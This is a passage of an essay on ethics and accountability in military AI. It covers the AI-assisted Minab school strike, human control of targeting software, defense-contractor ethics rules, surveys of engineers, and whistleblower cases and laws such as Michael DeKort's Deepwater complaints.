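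A school in the town of Minab was among the places hit on the first day. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and cited grounds to believe the US strike was a war crime (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The site had changed, but the military had not adequately updated its intelligence record (Chennamkulath, *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, 2026). By September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

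AI's role in the strike is less certain. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who said that old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had contributed to the strike. This summary of the officials' account comes from *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than the officials did. As of late October, the Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

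David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, an investigator would still need to know what that person saw, whether the screen showed the age of the record, how many other targets were waiting, and whether anyone could have delayed the strike to get a new photograph.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). More AI could be a sensible response to this error, since software that compares every target with a recent image might detect a playground that a hurried analyst would miss. But if the software relies on the same outdated record, it will only confirm the mistake.

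### When automation protects people

Human judgment can also fail. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending. An automatic warning that the report contradicted the radar might have saved the passengers.

Automation also saved lives in Iraq. The Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused casualties or damage. Hawley supports a high level of automation against a large missile attack, because an operator who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed and let missiles through. If those missiles were heading for a city, they would kill civilians.

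Boardman and McNeish add that live supervision is sometimes impossible, for example when an enemy jams the radio link. People can then exercise control by setting limits in advance on where and for how long the system operates, what it may do, and when it must stop. A commander might restrict the targeting aid to one stretch of road for six hours, and let it target tanks but not trucks, because civilians also drive trucks. These limits could protect a family better than an operator who has 20 seconds to judge a blurry picture.

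However, earlier control depends on the people who set the limits. Patriot officials had plenty of time to choose the missile criteria, but their criteria were broad enough to include a Tornado. Planners also published return routes that did not account for the positions of the Patriot batteries. In Minab, a rule allowing strikes only on listed military sites would not have protected the school, because the military's record reportedly still labeled it a military site. The people who set such limits also need current and independent information, and someone has to be able to change the limits when conditions change.

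Bode and Watts treat human control at the moment of use as decisive. That standard is too strict for a ship with a few seconds to stop a missile. But most of the argument for speed comes from missile defense, and it does not carry over easily to planned strikes. A building will still be there after an analyst checks a new photograph. If a military has no time for that check, it is usually because its commanders chose the pace, and they can slow it down.

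## What contractors and their engineers mean by ethics

In US defense companies, "ethics" mostly means dealing honestly with the government, such as by submitting accurate bills, reporting genuine test results and not paying bribes. Elaine Thomas broke this kind of rule when she falsified test results for the Navy's steel. A designer whose targeting aid gives the operator too little time to refuse a target probably hasn't broken such a rule, as long as the product matches the specification. The word took on this narrow meaning in the 1980s, after a series of procurement scandals.

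### The Packard Commission and the industry's promise

In May 1985, 45 of the Pentagon's 100 largest contractors were under investigation, in 131 cases. Investigators suspected them of mischarging labor, substituting products, taking kickbacks from subcontractors and making false claims. The press concentrated on spare parts, but *In Defense of Ethics* notes that a commission appointed by President Reagan and led by David Packard, a founder of Hewlett-Packard, did not consider these the root of the problem.

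*Conduct and Accountability* (1986), a report by the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, argued that contractors should police themselves. The commission doubted that any number of auditors could police the industry, and noted that the Justice Department declined to prosecute about six in ten of the possible fraud cases that federal agencies referred to it. In a poll the commission ordered that January, Americans estimated on average that waste and fraud consumed almost half the defense budget. The commission thought this was almost certainly wrong and that inefficiency cost far more than dishonesty, but it also feared that mistrust would weaken support for important defense programs.

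Eighteen companies responded by founding the Defense Industry Initiative on Business Ethics and Conduct, according to the initiative's *Who We Are*. It had 24 members according to a White House statement of June 12 (Reagan Library, 1986), and at least 32 companies had signed by the time the final report appeared. Each company promised to write a code of conduct, train employees in it, let them report violations without fear, disclose its own breaches of procurement law, share its methods with other members, and account publicly for its progress.

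The Packard Commission wrote that people at defense companies have "unique and compelling obligations" to the armed forces, taxpayers and the nation. The initiative's document similarly lists obligations to customers, shareholders and the nation. Neither list mentions the people a weapon might hit. The omission is understandable in a response to fraud, but companies built their ethics programs on that response.

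### Counting codes instead of misconduct

In early 1986 the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, surveyed major contractors for the commission. It found that defense firms were more likely than American companies generally to have a code. But only a third of the codes covered the areas where misconduct was most common, such as billing, quality control and substituted materials. Half the companies with codes gave copies to every employee. Barely one in five codes explained how the company would protect someone who reported wrongdoing.

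The survey asked companies about their policies, so it could not show how many employees had seen misconduct, how many had reported it, or what had happened to those who reported it and the people they accused. The initiative's annual questionnaire had the same limitation. Its 18 questions covered whether a company had a code, a training program and a confidential way to report violations, but not how many reports came in or how many proved true. A company could give good answers every year while its employees were too frightened to call the hotline. Even a trusted hotline depends on someone noticing the misconduct, and at Bradken's foundry decades passed before a colleague noticed the altered test cards.

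Government rules later adopted the same approach. When officials proposed a rule in February 2007, they noted that the procurement regulation covered improper business practices but not a contractor's responsibility to have an ethics code (Federal Register, 2007). The current clause, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *52.203-13 Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct*, requires contractors to have a written code within 30 days of winning a contract. The regulation's *3.1004 Contract clauses* applies the clause to contracts worth more than $7.5 million that last at least 120 days. The contractor must tell the agency's inspector general in writing if it has credible evidence of fraud, bribery, a conflict of interest, an illegal gift or a false claim connected with the contract. The regulation's *3.1003 Requirements* allows the government to bar a company from contracts if one of its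 leaders knowingly fails to disclose such evidence in time, even where the clause does not apply.

Larger contractors must also run a training program, audit themselves and provide a hotline. Small businesses and companies selling a commercial product or service are exempt from these duties. An AI laboratory that sells the military its ordinary commercial service would therefore need a code, but the clause would not require it to have a hotline. The clause may not apply at all under an other transaction agreement.

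Officials proposed a broad rewrite of the regulation in June 2026 (Government Executive, 2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process for Contractors' Proprietary Information* says the proposal keeps the requirement for ethics codes. The National Law Review describes a shift from uniform procedures toward more flexible, risk-based standards.

These rules matter for safety because every later check relies on honest test results. The clause also requires contractors to promote a culture that "encourages ethical conduct," which a company could read broadly. But a contractor that designs a screen hiding the age of an intelligence record commits none of the listed offenses if the contract allows it. Trade associations come a little closer to addressing how products are used. The National Defense Industrial Association's principles, in its *Ethics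 Source*, include complying with export controls and embargoes, which affect who receives a weapon.

### What executives at AI companies said

Commercial AI companies did not develop under these rules, and their executives use the word "ethics" more loosely. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis that appeared online in October 2025, examines why such companies work with the Pentagon or avoid it. Bowne invited 370 US firms whose products might have a defense use. Executives and managers at 111 of them completed a 73-question survey, and he interviewed 15, including seven chief executives.

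Nobody in the survey disagreed that ethics in developing and using AI was important to their company. About 76 percent trusted the Pentagon, at least somewhat, to use AI ethically. About 65 percent were comfortable with lethal uses of their own product, 25 percent were neutral, and 11 percent were uncomfortable.

Bowne first asked interviewees how their company decides whether to pursue a contract, then what they liked and disliked about the Pentagon as a customer and how it compared with other customers. Nearly everyone discussed ethics, but no one called military use an absolute "deal breaker." One executive did use that phrase about a contract clause that would have given the government unlimited rights to the company's intellectual property.

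Bowne concluded that his interviewees had no shared meaning for "ethics." Several people from start-ups said that their firms would not be comfortable supplying technology for lethal use, even with a human in control. An executive at a large company would build language translation, computer vision and rugged computers for the military, but probably not anything "of a uniquely military capability." He compared this to making cars but not tanks. If the military then trained the vision software for its own purposes and put it on a drone, he said, "that's up to you." Others had no such limit and wanted US forces to have the best weapons. One interviewee worried that lethal use would close off the commercial market, which makes ethics partly a question about sales.

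His sample probably leans toward companies friendly to the military. The participants volunteered, about 77 percent of the firms had already performed a Pentagon contract, and he told everyone he worked for the Department of Defense. The study also predates the department's 2025 agreements with the AI laboratories. Above all, he spoke to people who make business decisions, and their engineers may think differently.

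### What engineers believe

*DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*, from the research institute CSET, compares two surveys of technical staff. In CSET's own 2019 survey, 38 percent of AI professionals felt positive about working on Pentagon projects and 40 percent felt neutral. They preferred humanitarian projects to battlefield ones, and 59 percent named causing harm as the most convincing reason to refuse. The think tank RAND surveyed software engineers at technology companies and defense contractors, along with graduates of leading computer science programs. Most were comfortable with a wide range of military uses, but 71 percent were uncomfortable with AI that uses lethal force unsupervised. At three large software companies, at least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon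 Valley Over Military Use*.

| Survey | When | Who answered | Responses | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 2019 | AI professionals at US companies | 164 | 1.4% |
| RAND | December 2020 to April 2021 | Software engineers | 1,178 | 1.1% |
| Bowne | Thesis submitted February 2023 | Executives and managers at AI firms | 111 | 30% |

The response rates imply that roughly 12,000 people received the first survey and more than 100,000 received the second. Almost none of them responded. The results don't show whether engineers who dislike the military were more or less likely to answer. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, the data plan for RAND's survey, discloses that the Pentagon paid for the survey, which could also have discouraged some people from answering.

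Both surveys also came before AI laboratories had large military contracts and before the war with Iran. They measured how people felt about categories of work, so they provide little evidence about what engineers do when a deadline conflicts with a worry about the people a weapon could hit. An engineer who is comfortable with targeting software in general might still object to a particular design, and one who is uncomfortable might build it anyway to keep the job.

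### Athena AI

Australia has tried to give engineers a procedure for handling such worries. Its defense department published a method in 2021 that covers who is responsible for an AI system, how people control it, why they should trust it, whether its use is lawful, and how it records its actions. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method developed alongside Athena AI, a program that warns its operator about people and objects soldiers must not attack. The program searches for noncombatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury.

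The team began with scenarios from a former military lawyer, in which someone must make a difficult decision with limited military intelligence. It then held workshops with philosophers, lawyers and specialists in how people use machines. These produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. A separate table lists each ethical risk, what to do about it, who must do it and by when. The team goes through this table at every project milestone.

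This work shaped the product. The scenarios helped determine the software's rules and the layout of the operator's screen, which shows the AI's confidence and the probability of blast damage. Engineers can trace each neural network to its training data and its results on new footage. The team also gave the AI extra training to reduce ethical risks. But the ethics work began with the project, so there is no earlier version to compare with, and some of these features might have appeared anyway.

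Most of the paper's six authors were judging their own employers' work. Four worked for Trusted Autonomous Systems, a defense research center that helped design the product, and a fifth worked for Athena AI. They wrote that the project had created "a genuine ethics-focused culture" and that its reputation had brought in business. Australian defense scientists were independently evaluating the product's human factors, but the paper contains no error rates.

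Those rates matter because if Athena AI overlooks a wounded soldier, an operator who has learned to rely on its warnings may take the lack of one as permission to shoot. Testers could check for this by showing the same scenes to operators with and without the software and counting how many protected people each group would have attacked.

### The Future Combat Air System

The Future Combat Air System is a European plan for crewed fighters that work with drones through a shared data network. Jens Hälterlein examines its ethics program in a chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025). In 2021, a group of Airbus engineers assessed the plan against a European Commission checklist of 131 questions about trustworthy AI. They concluded that designers must define meaningful human control and build it in at key points, and that the level of control can vary by mission.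 They also acknowledged that human intervention reduces efficiency.

Wolfgang Koch, a computer scientist in the project's working group on responsible technology, prefers a different standard, "accountable responsibility," which requires the design to ensure that a particular person is always responsible. Koch argues that automation can help, because software that sorts large amounts of data helps that person understand the situation. He also thinks the operator needs moral training, and he draws on the German military's tradition of teaching soldiers to take personal responsibility for how they carry out orders.

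Engineers put some of these ideas into a simulator called the Ethical AI Demonstrator. In one exercise, drones search for vehicles that support enemy air defenses. The software shows the operator an aerial picture with one object labeled as a Russian air defense vehicle, with a probability of 83 percent. An enlarged view marks the parts the software recognized as a cannon and a radar. The operator can investigate further before confirming or rejecting the target. The main change in the design is that the operator sees some of the evidence along with the conclusion.

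Hälterlein thinks this is not enough. An operator who checks every object loses the speed that justified the software, and one who skips the checks has to trust it. Marking the radar does not explain why the software classified it as one. The picture is also unusually easy because it contains only two vehicles. On a busy street the software would have to leave some objects out, so someone would have to choose how likely an object must be to be a target before the software shows it. A low threshold would mark more civilian vehicles as targets, while a high one would hide more real targets.

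The 83 percent figure deserves the same suspicion. Even if it is accurate, 17 of every 100 objects with that score are something else, perhaps another military vehicle or a farmer's truck. An operator needs to know which mistakes are likely, and a single number does not provide that.

Hälterlein is more independent than Athena AI's evaluators, but his evidence is also limited. He coordinates a German research project on meaningful human control and judged the demonstrator from published papers and an image of its screen. The loss of speed may be smaller than he suggests, because an operator could check only the doubtful objects and still finish sooner than someone searching the whole picture unaided. Neither he nor the designers reported a trial measuring how many errors operators catch with the extra evidence, so his claim that operators cannot fairly answer for these decisions is plausible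 but untested, as is Koch's claim that they can.

### Whether designers answer for how a weapon is used

Hälterlein ends by asking whether ethical engineers should refuse to develop military technology. The executive who compared cars with tanks would let the military decide how to use the software he sells, and there is a serious case for his view. Voters can remove a government that misuses a weapon, but they cannot remove an engineer or a chief executive. Officials may have intelligence that the engineer lacks, and they have to answer for what happens if soldiers go without the equipment. Several of Bowne's interviewees pointed out that the law of armed conflict binds the military, while commercial customers mostly follow ethical principles by choice. If an engineer refuses, someone less careful may do the job.

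One argument for holding designers partly responsible is that they make decisions elected officials never see. Whoever sets the threshold in a target-recognition program helps decide how many civilian vehicles it marks for attack, and a minister may approve the program without knowing about this choice. If designers can foresee the result, it seems wrong to excuse them because somebody else gave the final order, just as it would be wrong to excuse a carmaker that knew its brakes would fail. Excusing them would also shift the blame to the operator, who had the least influence over the design.

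A company that makes a general-purpose camera cannot foresee every use, so it would be unreasonable to hold it responsible for all of them. The executive's software is a harder case, because he had already imagined it on a drone. He might not be responsible for each strike, but he would at least owe the military an honest account of the errors the software tends to make.

Supporters of both positions should be able to accept that duty, since a government cannot make a good decision about a weapon whose faults its supplier has hidden. They disagree about what a designer may do after disclosing everything and being overruled. The democratic objection to refusing is much stronger against a supplier's limits, such as the two that Anthropic set on military use of its models, than against one engineer's refusal to take part. An engineer who leaves a project rarely stops it, so the damage to democratic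 control is small, although leaving may be very hard on the engineer. A company that the military cannot easily replace has something closer to a veto.

The American public is divided on the point. Morning Consult polled 1,976 US adults in February 2026 for a think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Seventy-three percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits on their products. When asked specifically about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, 58 percent of Democrats and 43 percent of Republicans supported letting companies restrict those uses. Yet 81 percent in each party said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Many people apparently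 want that limit but would rather a company not impose it.

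## What happens to engineers who object

An engineer who thinks a military product is unsafe, or that the military should not use it in a certain way, usually tells a manager first. If the manager does nothing, the engineer can go to someone else in the company, the government, a court or the public.

| Route | What it can achieve | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | A cheap fix before delivery | The manager also answers for the schedule, and may move the engineer to other work |
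| Company ethics office | A hearing outside the engineer's own team | The office works for the company and mostly handles fraud and bribery |
| Inspector general | An investigator who can read the contract and the test records | Slow, and able to recommend changes but not to order them |
| Congress | Public testimony, and pressure on the agency that is paying | Members may lose interest, or use the case for their own ends |
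| False Claims Act suit | Money for the government and a share for the engineer | Years in court, and no case unless someone made a false claim |
| Press | Quick public attention | Dismissal, and prosecution if the material is classified |
| Resignation | An end to the engineer's own part in the work | Lost pay and access, while the work usually continues |

Michael DeKort, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, tried all of these except resignation when he objected to the equipment on a group of US Coast Guard patrol boats. An inspector general, a House committee and a federal court all examined his complaints, so outsiders can check how much he got right.

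### DeKort's objections at Lockheed Martin

The boats were part of Deepwater, a 25-year program to replace or modernize the Coast Guard's ships and aircraft. The Congressional Research Service (2007) called it the largest and most complex purchase in the Coast Guard's history. In June 2002 the Coast Guard gave the contract to Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The work included lengthening 49 patrol boats from 110 feet to 123 and modernizing their electronics. Lockheed was responsible for the electronics and Northrop for the hulls.

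DeKort became lead systems engineer for the boats' electronics in the summer of 2003. By then the final design review was over, and Lockheed had bought most of the equipment for the first boats. At a hearing in April 2007, printed as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Compliance with Requirements of the Coast Guard’s Deepwater Contract* (2007), he described what he found. Lockheed had bought radios for the small open boats that the cutters carry, and the radios were not weatherproof. Managers told him that the Coast Guard had accepted the design and that they would make no change that affected cost or schedule. Lockheed then ordered five more of the radios. It happened to rain on the day the Coast Guard tested them, and Lockheed agreed to replace them only after several shorted out.

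DeKort had no similar lucky test to support his other objections. The cameras that guarded the boats in port left blind spots around the bridge. According to Unger's (2007) engineering ethics case study, *Michael DeKort*, a fifth camera costing about $1,000 would have covered them. In December 2003 a Coast Guard security inspector wrote that the four cameras seemed to cover every direction. DeKort wanted to correct him, but by his account, managers replied that if the inspector believed he had full coverage, they were not going to tell him otherwise.

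DeKort also complained that many cables would give off toxic smoke in a fire and that the communications cables lacked the shielding that keeps secret signals from leaking. He then had his team check whether the equipment mounted outside could survive bad weather. The first item they checked, an infrared camera for navigating in poor visibility, would fail at minus 5 degrees Fahrenheit. He told Congress that managers ordered the team not to check the rest.

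DeKort went to higher managers, several times to the ethics office, and eventually to the chief executive and the board. Unger writes that the ethics office declined to support him in any way. Lockheed removed him from the lead position in February 2004. Thomas Rodgers, who ran Lockheed's part of Deepwater, told the committee that he had helped DeKort get a meeting with the vice president of engineering but never heard what came of it. Rodgers also said he had not known that the outside equipment fell short. Although DeKort was heard, the person responsible for cost and schedule never had to address his objections.

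The managers had some reason to resist. The first delivery had already slipped from November 2003 to March 2004, and a company that reopened an approved design whenever an engineer objected would struggle to deliver anything. But the customer's approval is a good defense only if the customer knew about the problem, and DeKort's story about the cameras suggests that some managers preferred the customer not to know.

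### The inspector general and the video

On February 10, 2006, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Coast Guard, received a hotline complaint with four allegations about the boats, and an inquiry began six days later. DeKort had also approached the Coast Guard and members of Congress, and he said the press would not cover the story. On August 3 he posted a 10-minute video on YouTube. Lockheed laid him off within days, according to MediaPost, but the timing alone does not show why. The Navy Times, the Washington Post and NPR then covered his claims.

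Lockheed and the Coast Guard answered that DeKort had been off the program for 18 months and was relying on outdated documents, according to *Final Word on YouTube Whistleblower* (2006). The inspector general's investigation began almost six months before the video, though Unger lists it among the video's consequences. The video did bring publicity, which probably helped get DeKort in front of Congress.

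The DHS Office of Inspector General's *110′/123′ Maritime Patrol Boat Modernization Project* (2007) upheld two of the four allegations:

| Allegation | What the contract required | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke from cables | Low-smoke type for all added cable | Upheld: about 85 cables on each cutter did not comply |
| Weather damage to outside equipment | Ability to work in specified weather | Upheld: 30 items on each cutter and 12 on each small boat failed the requirement or had no test against it |
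| Leaking communications | "Shielded" cable | Not upheld: the cable met the contract, and tests on two cutters found no leak from it |
| Gaps in camera coverage | A video surveillance system | Not upheld: the contract gave no number of cameras and did not ask for all-round coverage |

Investigators could reach these findings because they compared each allegation with the wording of the contract, the test results and the company's own paperwork. DeKort had good grounds for concern about the cable, since federal guidance recommended a braided metal shield. But he was mistaken that Lockheed had breached the contract, which did not require braiding, and instruments detected no secret signals leaking from the cable on those two boats.

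The camera finding vindicates Lockheed less. The blind spots existed, as DeKort said, and the inspector general was concerned that the contractor had knowingly designed a system with gaps and that the Coast Guard had accepted it. DeKort lost on this point because the requirement did not specify what the cameras had to see. He had argued in an email to Lockheed's chief executive that the question was whether the company was "doing the right thing," not whether the contract covered it, but an investigator who measures a product against its contract can do little to settle that question.

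### How self-certification failed

Integrated Coast Guard Systems delivered eight converted boats between March 2004 and January 2006, each with a signed certificate that the work met the contract. In principle, such certificates save the buyer from repeating every check, but the system works only if the supplier is honest and careful, or if someone reads the certificates.

The contractor wrote on the certificate for the first boat's weather requirements that no requirement applied and that certification was "not really beneficial," although the same form cited the military standard that set the weather limits. The inspector general concluded that the Coast Guard would have noticed the problem if it had reviewed the form. The Coast Guard instead learned of the problem in July 2005, after it had accepted most of the boats.

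Leo Mackay, who ran the joint company, offered the House committee an innocent explanation. He said the program had at first assigned the weather standard only to the hull work, and a shipyard representative had signed the form. Everyone agreed only in mid-2005, he said, that the standard also covered the electronics. This could account for the signature, but it is harder to reconcile with DeKort's testimony that his team had the weather requirements shortly before the first delivery. The inspector general also found that the requirements were clear, and that a contractor who was unsure should have asked before buying the equipment.

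In August 2006 the contractor asked for waivers. It argued that testing each item would be expensive and that the boats would probably never face such weather, since all eight were in Florida. The inspector general pointed out that structural problems had forced the Coast Guard to base them there, and that the contractor could not have known this would happen when it bought the equipment. The contractor had also asked for permission to use the smoky cables, in May 2004. The Coast Guard approved them that December, when at least four boats already had them, without finding out how toxic or flammable they were.

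The Coast Guard promised to rely less on self-certification, use outside reviewers and settle waiver requests before anyone installed the equipment. In April 2007 it took over management of the program from the joint company. DeKort told Congress that such changes did not address the real problem, because any one of dozens of people could have stopped the problems under the old rules, and he wanted those people held to account. He was right that a new procedure does not make anyone honest. But a reviewer could have caught the false entry on the first boat's certificate just by reading it, which would have taken no courage.

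### The hull failures were a separate matter

The Coast Guard withdrew all eight boats from service on November 30, 2006, because their lengthened hulls were buckling. It later decommissioned them and sought $96 million back. The inspector general stated that the withdrawal was unrelated to the electronics.

Other engineers had warned about the hulls. Scott Sampson told the House committee that the Navy office where he once worked had warned the Coast Guard that the planned extension was likely to fail. The government later sued Bollinger Shipyards, the subcontractor that lengthened the boats. It alleged that Bollinger had calculated the hull's strength three times and sent the Coast Guard the highest figure, 5,232, while using 3,037 in its own documents. A court of appeals revived the suit in December 2014, according to 600 Camp's *False Claims complaint stays afloat*. The buckled hulls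 made Deepwater notorious and so drew attention to DeKort, but they are not evidence that he was right about the electronics.

### How the False Claims Act works

Congress passed the False Claims Act during the Civil War, when suppliers were cheating the Union army. A company violates it by knowingly submitting a false claim for government money or using a false record to get a claim paid. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a company cannot protect itself by refusing to check. If managers did order DeKort's team to stop checking equipment, the order could have helped show that Lockheed acted knowingly.

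When a private person sues on the government's behalf, the complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, and often for years, while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over the case. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The whistleblower usually gets 15 to 25 percent of the proceeds if the government takes over and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. A court can reduce the share, for example if the whistleblower planned the fraud.

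Another Lockheed engineer, Rabinowitz, did comparatively well. According to his lawyers, Phillips & Cohen, he investigated a communications system on larger Coast Guard cutters after a crew had trouble hearing a helicopter that was trying to land. He alleged in his complaint that he repeatedly reported the fault to his superiors and that Lockheed then laid him off. In January 2018 the company settled for $2.2 million in cash and, unusually, repairs to the equipment worth another $2.2 million, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Lockheed Martin Agrees To Pay $4.4 Million To Resolve Claims*. Rabinowitz received $990,000, or 22.5 percent of the total.

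Many whistleblowers receive no money. In May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Texas, held that a whistleblower who receives no share of a settlement cannot recover legal fees either, according to the legal blog 600 Camp. Mealey's *5th Circuit* (2026) reported that the government in that case had settled with an Army contractor without pursuing the whistleblower's claims.

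The act suits complaints about false certification much better than complaints about lawful but troubling uses. Under the Fifth Circuit's rule, a false certification case needs a broken requirement, a statement that the company had met it, and a payment that depended on that statement. Suppose the contract for the invented targeting aid requires the screen to show each target for 20 seconds before the operator can approve it. If the company removes the delay, certifies that it works and sends a bill, an engineer may have a case. If the contract never mentions a delay and operators approve targets after two seconds, the company has made no false statement about one, so the engineer has no case, even if he or she is right that people will die as a result.

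DeKort alleged in his suit that Lockheed had talked the Coast Guard into replacing many of the contract's "shall" statements with looser guidance, to give itself more freedom. Judge Reed O'Connor (2010), in *United States Ex Rel. Dekort v. Integrated Coast Guard Systems*, dismissed this claim because a statement that guidance will produce better boats cannot be proved true or false. A contractor therefore takes much less legal risk by weakening a safety requirement before signing the contract than by breaking it afterward.

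### How DeKort's suit ended

O'Connor let the main claims about false certificates proceed. He also declined to dismiss the camera and cable claims based on the inspector general's report alone, because he wanted to see the full evidence. He rejected Lockheed's argument that the case must fail because the Coast Guard had known about the defects. Such knowledge can still help a contractor if the government knew so much that the contractor cannot have meant to deceive anyone.

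DeKort was seeking $720 million for the government. Lockheed settled in October 2010, shortly before the trial, so no jury decided whether it had knowingly lied. Both sides agreed to keep the settlement amount secret. Washington Technology's *Lockheed agrees to settle Deepwater False Claims lawsuit* (2010) quoted the company as saying that it had "vigorously disputed" his claims and wanted to avoid the cost of a trial.

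ND Tex Blog's *Judge O'Connor Tosses False Claims Act Claim Against Northrop Grumman* reported that the judge dismissed the claim about the hulls the same month, because congressional hearings had already made those facts public and DeKort had no direct knowledge of them. Packel's *5th Circ. Sinks $96M FCA Suit Against Northrop-Lockheed JV* (2012) reported that the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his remaining claims in July 2012. A March 2010 change to the law lets the government oppose dismissals based on public disclosure, but it did not apply to DeKort's earlier suit. An engineer who is thinking of suing still has good reason to see a lawyer before talking to a reporter.

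DeKort received an award from an engineering society in 2008, but he had lost his job and spent about nine years on the dispute. None of the eight boats was in service by then, so his campaign could have done little for the crews he set out to protect. It may have helped later crews, because the Coast Guard had planned to use the same equipment across its new fleet.

### Protection from reprisal

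The main whistleblower law for employees of Pentagon contractors is section 4701 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. It bars contractors and subcontractors from firing, demoting or otherwise punishing an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing, including gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, gross waste of Pentagon funds, a violation of law related to a contract, and a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Employees who turn out to be mistaken are still protected if their belief was reasonable.

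The report must go to someone on the law's list, such as a member of Congress, an inspector general, a Pentagon official who oversees the contract, or a company employee whose job is to deal with misconduct. Congress added that last category in a 2013 law, years after DeKort complained to his managers. The list does not include journalists or the public, so a video like his would not qualify.

An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general, who must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous or falls outside the law. The department can order the company to reinstate the employee with back pay. If the department refuses or takes too long, the employee can sue. An engineer may therefore go without a salary for a year or more even if the complaint succeeds.

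It is unclear whether section 4701 protects people who work under other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon used to hire the AI laboratories in 2025. The section refers to a "contract or grant" and does not name these agreements. An employee could argue that a binding agreement is a contract in the ordinary sense. A company could answer that Congress treats these agreements as different from procurement contracts and grants. Engineers should not have to take that risk, and the Pentagon could remove it by writing the same protection into each agreement. The False Claims Act offers more certain protection because it covers any request for government money, "whether under a contract or otherwise," and has its own ban on retaliation. But that ban protects only people trying to stop a false claim.

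**Classified work.** The 2013 law created no new right to disclose classified information. An engineer who wants to report a problem in a secret program must go to an authorized recipient with the right clearance, usually an inspector general or certain congressional committees. Section 4701 also excludes reports about intelligence agencies by their contractors' employees, who have separate and narrower protection. This exclusion matters for AI companies because some of the Pentagon's biggest users of data, such as the National Security Agency, are intelligence agencies. Secrecy can also end a lawsuit, as it did when Nira Schwartz sued TRW over its missile defense software.

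### Objections at AI companies

Engineers at AI companies have mostly objected in groups and in public, usually to the purpose of the work rather than a defect in it. In April 2018 the New York Times reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video. Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

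Google gave the employees what they asked for, but other companies took over the work. Maven grew into the Palantir platform that US forces used to select targets in Iran. Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025.

In February 2026, the Washington Post described a former Google employee's complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors. The former employee said Google had helped an Israeli military contractor in 2024, while the promise was still in force. A customer had asked how to make Google's Gemini model better at recognizing things such as drones and soldiers in aerial video, and Google's staff had offered suggestions. Google replied that it had given ordinary help-desk advice and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any meaningful use.

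The complaint alleged that Google had misled investors by breaking a policy it had described to them, so it did not depend on the help being illegal. Like the False Claims Act, this approach requires a false statement, and it works only against a company that has made a promise. An investigator could check the customer's identity, the support messages, the account's records and what Google told investors. The small bill is good evidence against large-scale use, but helping with a small trial could still have broken the policy.

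In late February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that urged their leaders to hold to the same limits. Within days, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned on March 7. She said surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization deserved more deliberation than they got. OpenAI maintained that its agreement ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

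Kalinowski did not accuse anyone of fraud or breaking the law, so an inspector general or a court would have had little to investigate. Resigning let her state her objection in her own terms. Her resignation did not stop the agreement, though OpenAI had already added wording on surveillance after public criticism. Skilled AI engineers can find new jobs more easily than most defense workers, so their employers have more reason to listen. Signing a letter carries less personal risk than resigning, but the signatures do not show how many of the signers' colleagues disagree with them.

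### Whistleblower laws for AI

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with supporters from both parties. As introduced, it would protect employees who report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second protection could apply even when the company had not broken a law or contract. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and a company could not make them sign these rights away. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

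California has had a narrower law since January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks at large AI developers, and it requires those companies to provide an anonymous way to report such risks. But it covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill more than 50 people, and it excludes lawful activity by the federal government from that category. A safety engineer who warns that a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon is therefore likely to have more protection than one who warns that the military is lawfully using it to choose targets faster than anyone can check them.

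## What the AI laboratories' military contracts say

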